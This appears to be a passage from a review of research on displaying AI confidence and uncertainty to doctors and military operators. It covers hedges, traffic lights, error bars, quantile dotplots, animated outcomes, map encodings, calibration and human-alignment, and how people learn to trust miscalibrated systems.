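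A hedge also has to appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person who can't see the board tells an AI which piece to place. They showed 210 people recorded moves and asked how they would respond. With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell them from the right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to every message and a hedge to the wrong moves. With these changes, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

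That result shows what a nearly ideal hedge could achieve, because the researchers knew which moves were wrong. When they placed the hedges using the model's uncertainty, which detected errors little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55), people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. A hospital should therefore measure how well a model's uncertainty identifies its errors before using that uncertainty to place hedges. The hospital can add precise descriptions without waiting for that test. Unlike "possible abnormality", "shadow at the edge of the upper left lung" gives a doctor something to check.

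### Traffic lights and flags

A traffic-light display reduces a score to two or three categories that an operator can take in at a glance. Each change of colour acts as a decision threshold, whether or not the designer meant it to. If the light is green for every cancer risk below 10%, a woman with an 8% risk and a woman with a 2% risk both get green, although only the first needs a recall.

Markus and colleagues compared traffic lights with decimal numbers in a test with 104 people, about half of them students. Participants played customer service agents and matched each of ten emails to one of eight prepared replies, which an AI had ranked by how well they fitted. The AI ranked the right reply second for two of the emails.

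People did better with decimals on one email and with lights on another. For the first, the AI gave its first choice 0.50 and its second 0.24, which appeared as a yellow and a red light. Of the people who saw decimals, 96% chose the right reply, compared with 84% of those who saw lights. The red light may have put people off the right reply. For the second email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. Of the people who saw lights, 88% were right, compared with 66% of those who saw decimals. Two identical lights may have prompted people to read both replies, while the decimals showed which one the AI scored higher.

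This evidence is weak because it rests on a couple of emails that everyone saw in the same order. People who saw decimals also did better on a third email, for reasons the researchers could not explain, and the paper is inconsistent about which emails the AI got wrong. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a display should not make one answer look like the winner when two are too close for the system to separate reliably. People who saw the lights also reported a slightly higher workload, though the difference could be due to chance.

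A designer can also let a mark vary continuously with the probability. *Trusting AI* (Reyes and colleagues, 2025) compared binary and continuous displays with 147 people across three games. In Pac-Man, the binary display showed the path a ghost was most likely to take, and the continuous one showed up to four paths, with thicker arrows for likelier ones. In a penalty shoot-out, more vivid greens marked better places to aim. In Minesweeper, fainter colours marked squares with less certain predictions. Participants chose a move with the binary display, then saw the same scene with the continuous one and chose again.

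A third of participants changed their move in more than half of the scenes. With the extra information, trust in the AI rose for 48% and fell for 52%. People changed their moves in 56% of cases with colour saturation, 24% with arrow size and 11% with transparency. These figures don't establish which cue works best, because each cue appeared in only one game, and a penalty kick may be easier to reconsider than a move in Minesweeper. The study also didn't measure whether the new moves were better.

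Colours already have meanings that people can confuse with confidence. In experiments by Fygenson and colleagues, people associated red, yellow and green with danger more than they did any other encoding tested. A green light beside "collapsed lung" could mean that the software is sure or that the patient is safe. On many military maps, red already means hostile and green means neutral, so someone could misread a traffic light for confidence as showing whether a vehicle is hostile or neutral. Traffic lights suit quick decisions with an agreed threshold, if the light stands for the action ("scan" or "no scan") and the number is available to anyone who wants it.

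### Error bars, and why the bar misleads

A range is usually drawn as a line with a mark at the average. Many charts place this line on top of a solid bar that rises from zero, which biases judgement. Suppose a model predicts a hospital stay of 5 days, give or take 2, with longer and shorter stays equally likely. The bar covers 0 to 5, so 4 days falls inside it and 6 days falls outside. People tend to think 4 days is more likely than 6.

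Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, tested this with 96 people. Each saw averages with margins of error, framed as election polls, snowfall forecasts or investment returns, along with a red dot that marked a possible outcome. People who saw bar charts rated dots inside the bar as likelier than dots the same distance above it. The bias did not appear with three drawings that look the same above and below the average:

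- A gradient plot is solid near the average and fades towards the ends.
- A violin plot is widest where values are most likely and narrows as they become less likely.
- A box plot has a box around the middle half of the probability and thin lines for the rest.

The bias sometimes affected which way people bet. When asked whether the real outcome would be higher or lower than the red dot, they followed the average 83.2% of the time with bar charts and 87.4% to 89.2% of the time with the other drawings.

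Moving the numbers into a caption does not solve the problem. In a second test with 48 people, Correll and Gleicher wrote the possible outcome below the chart instead of drawing it. When the chart still had error bars, people followed the average 91.6% of the time, but the bias remained. When the text also replaced the error bars, the bias disappeared, but people followed the average 62.2% of the time and were more confident in their answers.

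Error bars are also ambiguous. Correll and Gleicher found 46 papers from a visualization conference that displayed averages, and 22 of them had unlabelled error bars. In the labelled ones, the bars stood for at least six different things, including the full range, the standard deviation and a 95% interval. If "5 days, give or take 2" describes one standard deviation of a bell-shaped distribution, about 32% of patients will fall outside the range, compared with only 5% if it describes a 95% interval. *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023) points out that the length of the bar doesn't give a probability either. A long bar and a short one can both cover 95% of the possible outcomes.

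Operators often act when an interval crosses a limit. Fygenson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people were more cautious when shown a 95% interval than a 50% interval. This makes sense if they were watching for the upper end of the interval to reach the limit. Someone who acts at that point is using a threshold of 25% with a 50% interval and 2.5% with a 95% interval, because those are the probabilities above each interval's upper end.

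A designer can take advantage of this habit. If the operator should act when the chance of exceeding a limit is above t, the interval should cover

1 − 2t

of the probability, with equal shares left out at each end. For a threshold of 10%, that means an 80% interval. The bar will then reach the limit at the point where the best action changes. This works only when one limit matters and everyone agrees on the threshold, and the screen should still state the coverage.

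Gradient and violin plots let people judge values anywhere in the range. A violin plot can also show two separate peaks, such as a short stay if a drug works and a long one if it doesn't, which an ordinary interval would hide. But to read a probability from either plot, people have to estimate an area or a shade. Correll and Gleicher note that viewers may be able to distinguish only a few levels of transparency.

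### Dots that people can count

People find it easier to count dots than to estimate areas. For example, an icon array for a 6% risk shows 100 small figures and colours in 6 of them. A quantile dotplot does the same for an uncertain quantity, such as the time until something happens.

Suppose a field hospital is waiting for a helicopter to evacuate a patient, and the software forecasts when it will land. The software finds the time by which the helicopter has a 2.5% chance of having landed, then the times for 7.5%, 12.5% and so on up to 97.5%. That gives 20 times, each of which represents a 5% share of the probability. It rounds them to the nearest minute and stacks a dot for each:

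| Minutes from now | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots (5% each) | ●● | ●●● | ●●●● | ●●●● | ●●● | ●● | ● | ● |

A medic who sees only "12 minutes" might bring the patient to the landing site at minute 12. Nine dots lie to the left of 12, so the helicopter would have a 45% chance of landing before the patient is there. If the medic will accept only a 10% chance of keeping the helicopter waiting, they can count two dots from the left. Both are at minute 9, so the patient must be there by minute 10. A medic with a different threshold could use the same picture.

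The number of dots limits how much detail the display can show. Twenty dots can't distinguish a 4% risk from a 6% risk, because both round to one dot. A radiologist with a threshold of 4.8% would need an icon array of 100 figures, or the percentage itself.

*When(ish) is My Bus* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced quantile dotplots for bus arrival times on phones. People's probability estimates had about 1.15 times less variance with the dots than with a density plot, a smooth curve that is highest over the likeliest times. This is a modest improvement in estimates, and it doesn't show that people made better decisions.

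Fernandes and colleagues tested decisions by asking 408 people to choose when to arrive at a bus stop, up to 40 times each. Participants earned coins, which determined their pay, for time spent on something worthwhile, such as watching television or having brunch with friends, and lost coins for waiting at the stop. The researchers scored each choice by dividing its average payoff by that of the best possible choice.

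By the last trial, people who saw 50 dots earned on average 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time, and they were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance at each minute that the bus had yet to arrive did nearly as well, although earlier researchers had worried that the public would find such curves confusing. Intervals and density plots did worse.

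The text displays gave a time and the chance that the bus would arrive then or later. How well they worked depended on the percentage in a way that would have been hard to predict. The 60% and 99% messages worked fairly well, but people who saw the 85% message improved very little with practice and did about as well as people given no information about uncertainty. A display of twenty dots gave about the same average payoff as the 99% message, with fewer poor decisions.

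This is some of the best evidence for any encoding, because it measures how well people decide when money is at stake. But participants saw the outcome after every choice, and much of the benefit came with practice. Operators who rarely learn how their cases turned out would need training on past cases with known outcomes.

People new to quantile dotplots would need an explanation of them. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people who had never seen a quantile dotplot found it fuzzier than a density plot. In a second pilot, people who were told how it worked ranked it as more concrete than the density plot.

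### Animated outcomes

A hypothetical outcome plot shows one possible outcome at a time. If a model forecasts recovery times after surgery and after drug treatment, the software picks one recovery time at random from each forecast, shows the pair for a fraction of a second, then picks another pair. A doctor can count the frames to see how often surgery brings the faster recovery.

Static drawings make this kind of comparison hard. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, showed 96 people the average concentrations of two chemicals in vials of sea water, with error bars that covered 95% of the vials. They asked how often a vial contained more of chemical B than of chemical A. The correct answer was about 75%, but most people guessed around 20% or 25%.

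The full experiment compared error bars, violin plots and animations that changed every 400 milliseconds. People who saw the animations made much more accurate judgements involving two or three quantities. For a single quantity, people did about equally well with all three displays on most questions.

Animation also takes time. A viewer sees 25 frames in 10 seconds. If surgery is faster in 75% of cases, even a viewer who counts perfectly will typically get a share that is off by about 9 percentage points. After a minute, or 150 frames, the typical error is still about 3.5 points. A commander who glances at the screen once sees a single outcome and may take it for the forecast. Animation therefore suits planning and training better than urgent work. If the designer knows which comparison matters, the software can simply print "surgery is faster in 75% of cases".

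### Marks on maps and images

On a map or an X-ray, the location of each mark already carries information, so designers usually show uncertainty by changing how the mark looks, and each way of doing this has a drawback.

Most people see blur as a sign of uncertainty, but Fygenson and colleagues found that a blurred interval looks wider than a sharp one. They note that sketchy or dashed lines also make it hard to see exactly where an edge is. On an X-ray, a doctor could mistake blur for a fault in the image and order another X-ray. Blurring the image itself would also hide the detail that the doctor needs to check.

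Showing uncertainty through transparency or saturation leaves a mark's edges where they are. A faint mark looks less certain than a solid one, but the same mark looks different over bright bone and dark lung, so two or three clearly distinct levels are safer than a continuous scale. A faint mark is also easy to overlook, which is dangerous if the uncertain cases are the ones that need attention. For example, a missile launcher identified with 40% confidence may deserve a closer look than a lorry identified with 99%.

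A heatmap colours each point of an image by its value, such as the model's uncertainty there. Reyes and colleagues note that the common rainbow scale can confuse people because its colours have no natural order, and that shades of a single colour make areas easier to compare. Hekler and Buettner warned that a heatmap can also draw a doctor's attention to gaps in the training data.

A value-suppressing palette shows both a value and its uncertainty at every point on a map by using fewer colours as uncertainty rises. A map of flood risk might use eight colours where the model's uncertainty is low, four where it is moderate, two where it is high, and a single grey where the model gives almost no information. This stops viewers from comparing places that the model can't distinguish. In effect, the software abstains one place at a time. People may read grey as "nothing here", much as some clinicians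 may have misread abstention in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. The key should therefore label grey "not known", and places that someone has to check need a separate mark.

### One cone or many paths

Forecasters often show the uncertainty in a storm's route as a cone that widens with time. The US National Hurricane Center has traditionally drawn its cone so that the centre of the storm stays inside about two-thirds of the time. People can misread the widening as growth of the storm. They can also mistake the edge of the cone for the limit of the danger, even though the centre may leave the cone and the wind and rain reach well beyond the centre.

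The alternative is to draw a sample of possible paths, called an ensemble. Fygenson and colleagues explain that ensembles let viewers judge the spread and shape of the forecasts but leave them to work out the most likely outcome. They add that summaries such as cones and intervals are compact and familiar, and that earlier research found people trusted them more than charts with several forecasts. But summaries can also lead people to treat the forecast as more definite than it is.

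An ensemble has a clear advantage when the possibilities fall into separate groups. Suppose a drone loses sight of a lorry near a fork in the road. A cone wide enough to include both branches would mostly cover fields, where the lorry is unlikely to be. Twenty sample paths, 14 along one road and 6 along the other, show both possible routes and roughly how likely each is. Viewers may still read too much into individual paths. A checkpoint that lies under one of the 20 paths is at no greater risk than a similar spot just beside it.

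### Taking uncertainty for something real

A deterministic construal error is reading a mark of uncertainty as a quantity or boundary in the world, as when people take a hurricane cone for the size of the storm. Fernandes and colleagues give the example of a forecast that tomorrow's high will be between 15 and 22 degrees (the figures here are illustrative). Some readers take 15 to be the overnight low, which the forecast does not give.

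The same error could do serious harm in medicine or war by changing what the operator does. A circle around a reported position might mean the target is somewhere inside, but an officer could read it as the area the target occupies or the reach of a weapon. A shaded band around a tumour might mean the software can't locate the edge, but a surgeon could read it as tissue the cancer has invaded.

People also read uncertainty into marks that don't represent it. Bus apps often label a bus "late" when it is behind its timetable. In pilot tests by Fernandes and colleagues, some people used this label to judge how reliable the predicted arrival time was, although the prediction already accounted for the delay, so the researchers removed the label.

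A designer can look for such errors by asking a few operators what the edge of a shape stands for and what lies just outside it. Asking only whether the display is clear can miss these errors, because someone who mistakes 15 degrees for the overnight low will still find the forecast clear. If operators answer wrongly, a direct label on the mark ("target is somewhere in this circle, 9 times out of 10") may help, or the designer can switch to dots or sample paths, which look less like physical boundaries.

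### Showing doubt about the forecast itself

An interval can show how much outcomes vary, but the forecaster may also have reasons to doubt the interval itself. For example, a model might predict a hospital stay of 3 to 7 days for a patient whose rare condition hardly appears in its training data. Fygenson and colleagues ran three experiments with 923 people to test ways of showing this doubt on a chart.

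Participants played grid operators during high fire risk. They saw a forecast of wind speed with a 50% interval and decided whether to cut the power before the wind passed 50 miles an hour. A correct choice earned 5 cents. Cutting the power always cost 2 cents, and leaving it on when the wind passed the limit cost 10. If p is the chance of passing the limit, cutting the power is the better choice when

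5p − 2 > 5(1 − p) − 10p,

which means when p is above 35%. The participants' best policy was therefore to leave the power on at 25% and cut it at 50%.

In the first experiment, some forecasts had a caption saying whether the forecasters' confidence was low or high. The high-confidence caption made little difference. The low-confidence caption made people more likely to cut the power when the chance of passing the limit was 25%, and less likely to cut it when the chance was 50% or 75%. It made people less sure of whichever action the forecast favoured, rather than simply more careful, so at 75% they left the power on more often in dangerous wind.

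In the experiment, the wind passed the limit as often as the chart indicated, regardless of the caption, so the caption pushed people away from the best choice on both sides of the threshold. Outside the experiment, low confidence might be a good reason to decide differently, but Fygenson and colleagues point out that nobody has established how differently. A hospital or command that adds such a caption should therefore also tell people how to respond to it, for example "few similar patients in the training data: ask a specialist".

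The other two experiments used blur, transparency or traffic-light colours instead of the caption or alongside it, either in small icons below the chart or on the interval itself. Colours in both positions, blurred icons and a transparent interval affected decisions in much the same way as text. With transparent icons or a dark fog around the interval, low confidence made people even more inclined to cut the power when risk was low, but these designs made less difference when risk was high. The fog was darkest when confidence was lowest, and people may have read its heavy black edge as a sign of danger.

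None of the visual designs clearly improved on a short caption, so text is a sensible default where there is room for it. In the experiments, "medium" confidence often had the same effect as "high", so two confidence levels may be enough.

### Matching the encoding to the decision

Sometimes no drawing is appropriate. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) uses "ignorance" for situations where nobody can give a meaningful probability or even a plausible range. Drawing a faint or blurred estimate would still suggest that the system had made one. The display should instead state that there is no estimate and why.

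For other decisions, the table below gives a starting point. The times are rough estimates, because some experiments, including those by Correll and Gleicher and by Reyes and colleagues, set no time limit.

| Decision | Time available | Encoding to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act or don't act, at one agreed threshold | Seconds | A flag that changes at the threshold and names the action | Cases just below the threshold look safe |
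| Compare one risk with a threshold that varies between cases | Seconds | The percentage for the outcome that matters | The reader doesn't know what it is a percentage of |
| Explain a risk to a patient or a new user | Minutes | A count out of 100, or an icon array | The total changes from one risk to the next |
| Check whether a quantity might pass a limit | Seconds | An interval whose end matches the threshold, with its coverage stated | People treat everything inside the range as equally likely |
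| Choose when to act, if both early and late are costly | Up to a minute, after practice | A dotplot with 20 or 50 dots | New users find it unfamiliar |
| Compare two or three uncertain quantities | Minutes | The probability that one exceeds the other, or an animation | A glance at an animation shows only one outcome |
| Choose where to search or send people | Minutes | Sample paths, with a count for each route | People read too much into a single line |
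| Choose which part of an image to check again | Seconds to minutes | A thin outline with a label, which the operator can hide | People take the outline for the edge of a real object |
| Decide how far to rely on a forecast in unusual conditions | Minutes | A range with a short caption that gives the reason for doubt and the next step | A bare "low confidence" makes people hesitate when they should act |
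| Decide without any usable estimate | Any | "Not assessed", with the reason | People read it as "nothing wrong" |

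## How people use a system's confidence, and where they go wrong

People generally follow a system more when it shows high confidence and less when it shows low confidence, but their decisions improve much less reliably. Most experiments on this question test members of the public on tasks such as guessing incomes or solving puzzles. These experiments can show how a confidence figure misleads people, but not how often it will do so in a hospital or a command post.

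### Better-matched trust without better decisions

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people guessed from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, made their own guess, and then chose between it and a model's. Some had to choose without seeing the model's guess. Half of the participants also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as the number of times out of 10 that the model was right about similar people.

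When participants saw the model's confidence score, they took its answer much more often if confidence was above 80%, as a designer would hope. Without the score, they took the answer about equally often at every level of confidence. But showing the score did not make their final answers more accurate.

The likely reason is that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model did better at every level of model confidence. When the model was confident, people usually agreed with it already, so the score could change few of their answers. Their own answers were no better than the model's when it was unsure. Unless participants could tell which of their own guesses were sound, their best choice was to take the model's answer whatever the score, so showing the score couldn't improve their decisions.

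Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also tried to give half of the participants an advantage by telling them that the model had not used marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. This made no clear difference, perhaps because leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point.

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, did find a benefit from showing uncertainty. They gave 445 people one of three tasks: guessing incomes from the same census data, judging credit risks, or predicting whether students would pass a course. Some participants had no help, some saw the AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a drawing of its uncertainty. The prediction produced most of the improvement. The drawing added a little more, though the p-value of 0.049 was barely under the usual 0.05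 limit. The drawing also made people's confidence in their own answers a better guide to whether they were right.

| | Zhang, Liao and Bellamy | Marusich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72, in eight groups of 9 | 445, in nine groups of about 50 |
| Accuracy of the AI on the cases used | 75% | 76% to 88%, depending on the task |
| Choice of cases | Equal numbers from each level of confidence | Cases on which the AI was about as accurate as usual |
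| Order of events | People answered, then chose between their answer and the AI's | People answered once, with the AI's information already on screen |
| Effect of showing uncertainty on accuracy | None found | Small gain |

The results may not conflict, because the smaller experiment could easily have missed a gain of this size. It also used many more doubtful cases than the model would normally be given, and people contributed least on those cases. People may also be slower to give up an answer they have already committed to.

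Marusich and colleagues found a benefit from showing people the AI's uncertainty, but this isn't evidence that people and the AI made up for each other's weaknesses. Of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty, only 7 were more accurate than the AI, and the other 141 would have done at least as well by always copying it. Of the 150 who saw the prediction alone, 2 were more accurate than the AI. The researchers had also checked the uncertainty estimates against the true answers for the cases they used, which nobody can do for a new patient.

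A second experiment with 600 people compared a needle on a scale with a dotplot, and a single probability with a spread of probabilities. No version did clearly better than the others. Dotplots had helped people choose when to catch a bus, but a more detailed display may add little to a yes-or-no question with one probability.

### The cases where people and the system disagree

Showing high confidence in a wrong answer can do harm. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered, saw advice marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice came from a script that was right on 10 of the puzzles.

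On eight puzzles, confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven puzzles this pattern was reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People tended to accept high-confidence advice that was wrong and reject low-confidence advice that was right.

The 20-point gain overstates what calibration can achieve. A calibrated system is still wrong on 10% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, whereas the matched puzzles had no confident errors. Fregosi and colleagues also had no group that saw the advice without confidence labels, so the experiment can't establish whether the labels helped overall. The labels influenced people even though they were misleading almost as often as they were helpful.

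Confidence scores that look good on average may still fail when the operator and the system disagree, which is when the operator most needs them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. For part of each match, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

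Across the tournaments, when people and AI disagreed, the AI's confidence was close to useless for working out which was right. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen. One AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team kept its answer, but a team that followed the more confident AI would have lost the points.

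Agreement could also mislead the players. When one AI teammate repeated a team's wrong answer, the rate of under-reliance rose to 64.5%. Strong teams were especially prone to this. People and AI together still did better than either alone, and the share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% as teams gained practice. The AI systems used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may have better confidence scores.

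An ordinary calibration test can miss this problem. Suppose a radiologist and a system agree on 900 of 1,000 X-rays, and the system's confidence is 30 points too high on the other 100. Those 100 are the only X-rays on which the system's confidence could change the radiologist's answer, but they add only about 0.03 to the expected calibration error. A developer can check for the problem by collecting operators' unaided answers to past cases and testing the system's confidence separately on the cases where the operators and the system disagreed.

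### How calibrated confidence can rule out the best decision

Even perfectly calibrated confidence does not guarantee the best decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes an earlier experiment in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it really was. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) set out to explain how uncalibrated figures could lead to better decisions than calibrated ones.

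One theorem concerns a person who forms an opinion, sees an AI's probability and then decides whether to act. It assumes that this person trusts higher confidence more. For example, a doctor who treats a patient when both the doctor and the AI are 70% confident that the treatment will help would also treat if both were 80% confident. The theorem states that in infinitely many situations, every policy that follows this seemingly sensible rule does worse than the best policy, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the doctor's own confidence is a sensible guide.

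For example, suppose the AI gives half of 1,000 patients a 40% chance of benefiting from a treatment and the other half a 60% chance. The treatment is harsh, so the doctor should give it only when the chance is above 65%. The doctor has also examined each patient and feels either sure or unsure that the treatment will help.

| AI's figure | Doctor | Patients | Number who would benefit | Actual chance | Best decision |
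|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Unsure | 250 | 25 | 10% | Don't treat |
| 40% | Sure | 250 | 175 | 70% | Treat |
| 60% | Unsure | 100 | 60 | 60% | Don't treat |
| 60% | Sure | 400 | 240 | 60% | Don't treat |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 200 of the 500 patients it gives a 40% chance of benefiting would benefit, as would 300 of the 500 it gives a 60% chance. The doctor's judgement is also useful, since about 64% of the patients the doctor feels sure about would benefit, compared with 24% of the others. Yet the only patients worth treating are those the doctor is sure about and the AI puts at 40%. A doctor who treats them, and who trusts the AI more when its confidence is higher, will mistakenly also treat the 400 patients the doctor is sure about and the AI puts at 60%.

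With a threshold of 65%, a needless treatment does 13 units of harm for every 7 done by withholding a useful one. Treating only the 250 patients at "40%, sure" prevents 175 × 7 = 1,225 units of harm and causes 75 × 13 = 975, a net gain of 250. Treating the 400 at "60%, sure" as well prevents another 1,680 units but causes another 2,080, which turns the gain into a loss of 150. The best this doctor can do is treat nobody and forgo the gain of 250 units.

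The AI's figure is an average over patients whom the doctor can tell apart. When the AI's figure is 40%, the doctor may have noticed something the model had no access to, which separates patients who will benefit from those who won't. When it is 60%, the doctor's opinion adds nothing, perhaps because the model has already used the same evidence.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore propose a further requirement, which they call human-alignment. The actual chance must never fall when the AI's figure, the person's confidence or both go up. In symbols, where a is the AI's figure and h is the person's confidence,

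P(true | a, h) ≤ P(true | a′, h′) whenever a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′.

The maximum alignment error is the size of the largest violation. In the example it is 70% − 60%, or 10 percentage points. If there are no violations, someone who trusts the system more when its confidence is higher can reach the best policy. If the violations are small, the unavoidable loss is small too.

One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, using levels of the person's own confidence as the groups. In the example, the screen would show 10%, 70%, 60% and 60% for the four rows, and the doctor could treat every patient whose figure is above 65%. But the doctor would have to record an opinion before seeing each figure. Two doctors with different opinions could also see different figures for the same patient, which the hospital would have to explain to them.

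The theorem proves that such situations exist but not that they are common. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also examined data from four real tasks and found signs that people made better decisions on tasks where the AI's confidence was better aligned with their own. The tasks differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment caused the better decisions.

### A card game, and how fast people could learn

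In a later experiment, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez deliberately varied alignment (*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, 2025). They recruited 703 people to play a game with piles of 65 red and black cards. In each of 24 rounds, the software drew a card from a pile, and the player guessed its colour after seeing 21 cards from the pile. The player then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess. Each point was worth 12 pence.

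The AI was designed to be perfectly calibrated. For example, it might give 46% for two piles, one with more red than that and one with less, so that 46% was right on average. The researchers controlled alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In the worst-aligned group, these cards tended to make piles with more red than the AI's figure look less red, and piles with less red look redder. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in that group, 0.06 in a group that saw a fair sample, and 0.10 in a group whose cards exaggerated the true difference.

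When their first guess was not the best one, players in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. The researchers separated rounds with good and bad first guesses to make the groups more comparable. But the groups still saw different cards, so alignment may not explain the whole difference.

A fourth group gives a better idea of what a designer could gain by realigning the AI's figures. These players saw cards chosen in the same misleading way as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had realigned the figures using answers from 302 other people. This reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. The rate at which players ended on the best guess rose by only 2 percentage points, whether their first guess had been good or bad. The evidence for a gain was strong after good first guesses and weak after bad ones. This is a small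 improvement for the amount of data collected, though more data or finer adjustments might produce a larger one.

Alignment may also affect how quickly people learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measure learning by regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over a series of T decisions. Let H be the number of levels of the operator's own confidence and B the number of figures the screen can show. Without alignment, there are situations in which any learner's expected regret grows at least in proportion to

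√(H × B × T).

With perfect alignment, they describe a learning method whose regret grows no faster than

√(H × T × log T),

so the number of figures on the screen no longer matters. The reason is that the best policy becomes a simple threshold on the AI's figure for each level of the operator's confidence. With four levels of confidence and 101 possible percentages, an operator without alignment may have to learn what to do in 404 separate combinations. With alignment, there are only four thresholds to learn. The same formula suggests that a screen with three levels of confidence, which leaves 12 combinations, would be easier to learn than one with percentages, although it would hide detail.

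Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the method on recorded data from the card game and another experiment. It could outperform a method that did not assume alignment, even when alignment was imperfect. The decision-maker was an algorithm rather than a person, and it saw the true outcome after every decision. Such feedback is realistic for a doctor who starts antibiotics and later gets the laboratory result regardless, but not for a commander who never finds out who was in a vehicle.

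### Learning to correct a miscalibrated system

If people could learn that a system's 90% really means 70%, poor calibration would matter less. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether 200 people could do this over 50 trials. Participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI judged to have more dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

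The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each:

| AI's confidence | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

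By the end, people with the overconfident AI did about as well as people with the standard one. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% in the last 10 trials. The reversed scale was much harder. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of people in that group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain this with a model of how people translate a displayed confidence c into a belief v that the AI is right:

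log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's baseline trust, which raises or lowers their belief at every level of confidence, and w is their sensitivity to the displayed confidence. If w is 0, they ignore the display, and if w is negative, they believe the system less as its displayed confidence rises. The average participant started with a b of about 0.60 and a w of about 0.69, and so read a displayed 50% as about 65% and a displayed 90% as about 89%.

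After each trial, the person compares the belief with what happened. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, so that the surprise is g − v. Then

- b changes by a learning rate × (g − v)
- w changes by another learning rate × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c)).

Suppose the AI shows the average participant 90% and turns out to be wrong. The surprise is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. In the overconfident group, the typical learning rates after an error were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, so b would fall to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The participant would then read 90% as about 82% and 50% as about 55%. By the end of the experiment, b in this group had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. With those values, a person reads 50% as about 13% and 80% as about 88%, which suits an AI that typically showed 50% when it was wrong.

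The model matched 75% of participants' individual decisions. On the reversed scale, successful learners ended with a w of about −2.15, which means they had learned to read the scale backwards. The others ended close to 0, so they had learned to disregard the figure but not to reverse it. In the treatment example above, a lower AI figure is the better sign only among patients the doctor feels sure about, which seems harder to learn than a scale that is reversed throughout.

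Operators who rarely learn the outcome may never adapt in this way. In the model, b and w change only when the person finds out whether the AI was right, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when that information is late or missing. The AI in their experiment also made unusually many errors, about 25 in 50 trials. An operator using a system that is right 95% of the time would need about 500 cases to see 25 errors. If the operator learned the outcome of only one case in 10, seeing that many errors would take about 5,000 cases, and the developer might have replaced the system by then. The confidence figures in the experiment also separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, so an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time, but the figures from real systems are much less informative.

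A change in the system can undo what people have learned. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that when researchers lowered the quality of an AI's advice during a task, people's performance fell sharply and only partly recovered. In a separate task about art, misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 34%. People who held up better against the bad advice also tended to do worse when the advice was right, which suggests that many were sceptical of the advice in general rather than good at spotting errors. Professional training may not solve this problem, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

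If the developer can't correct the confidence figure before operators see it, a training course could give operators the experience faster by showing them past cases with more errors than usual. The trainers should tell operators that errors will be rarer at work, or they may leave the course too suspicious of the system.

### A display that teaches may differ from one that informs

People also need to know how far to trust their own judgment, and a system's confidence can affect how well they know this. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 novices, who estimated the probability that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. They practised with the correct answers, then with an AI's predictions, and then took a test with neither.

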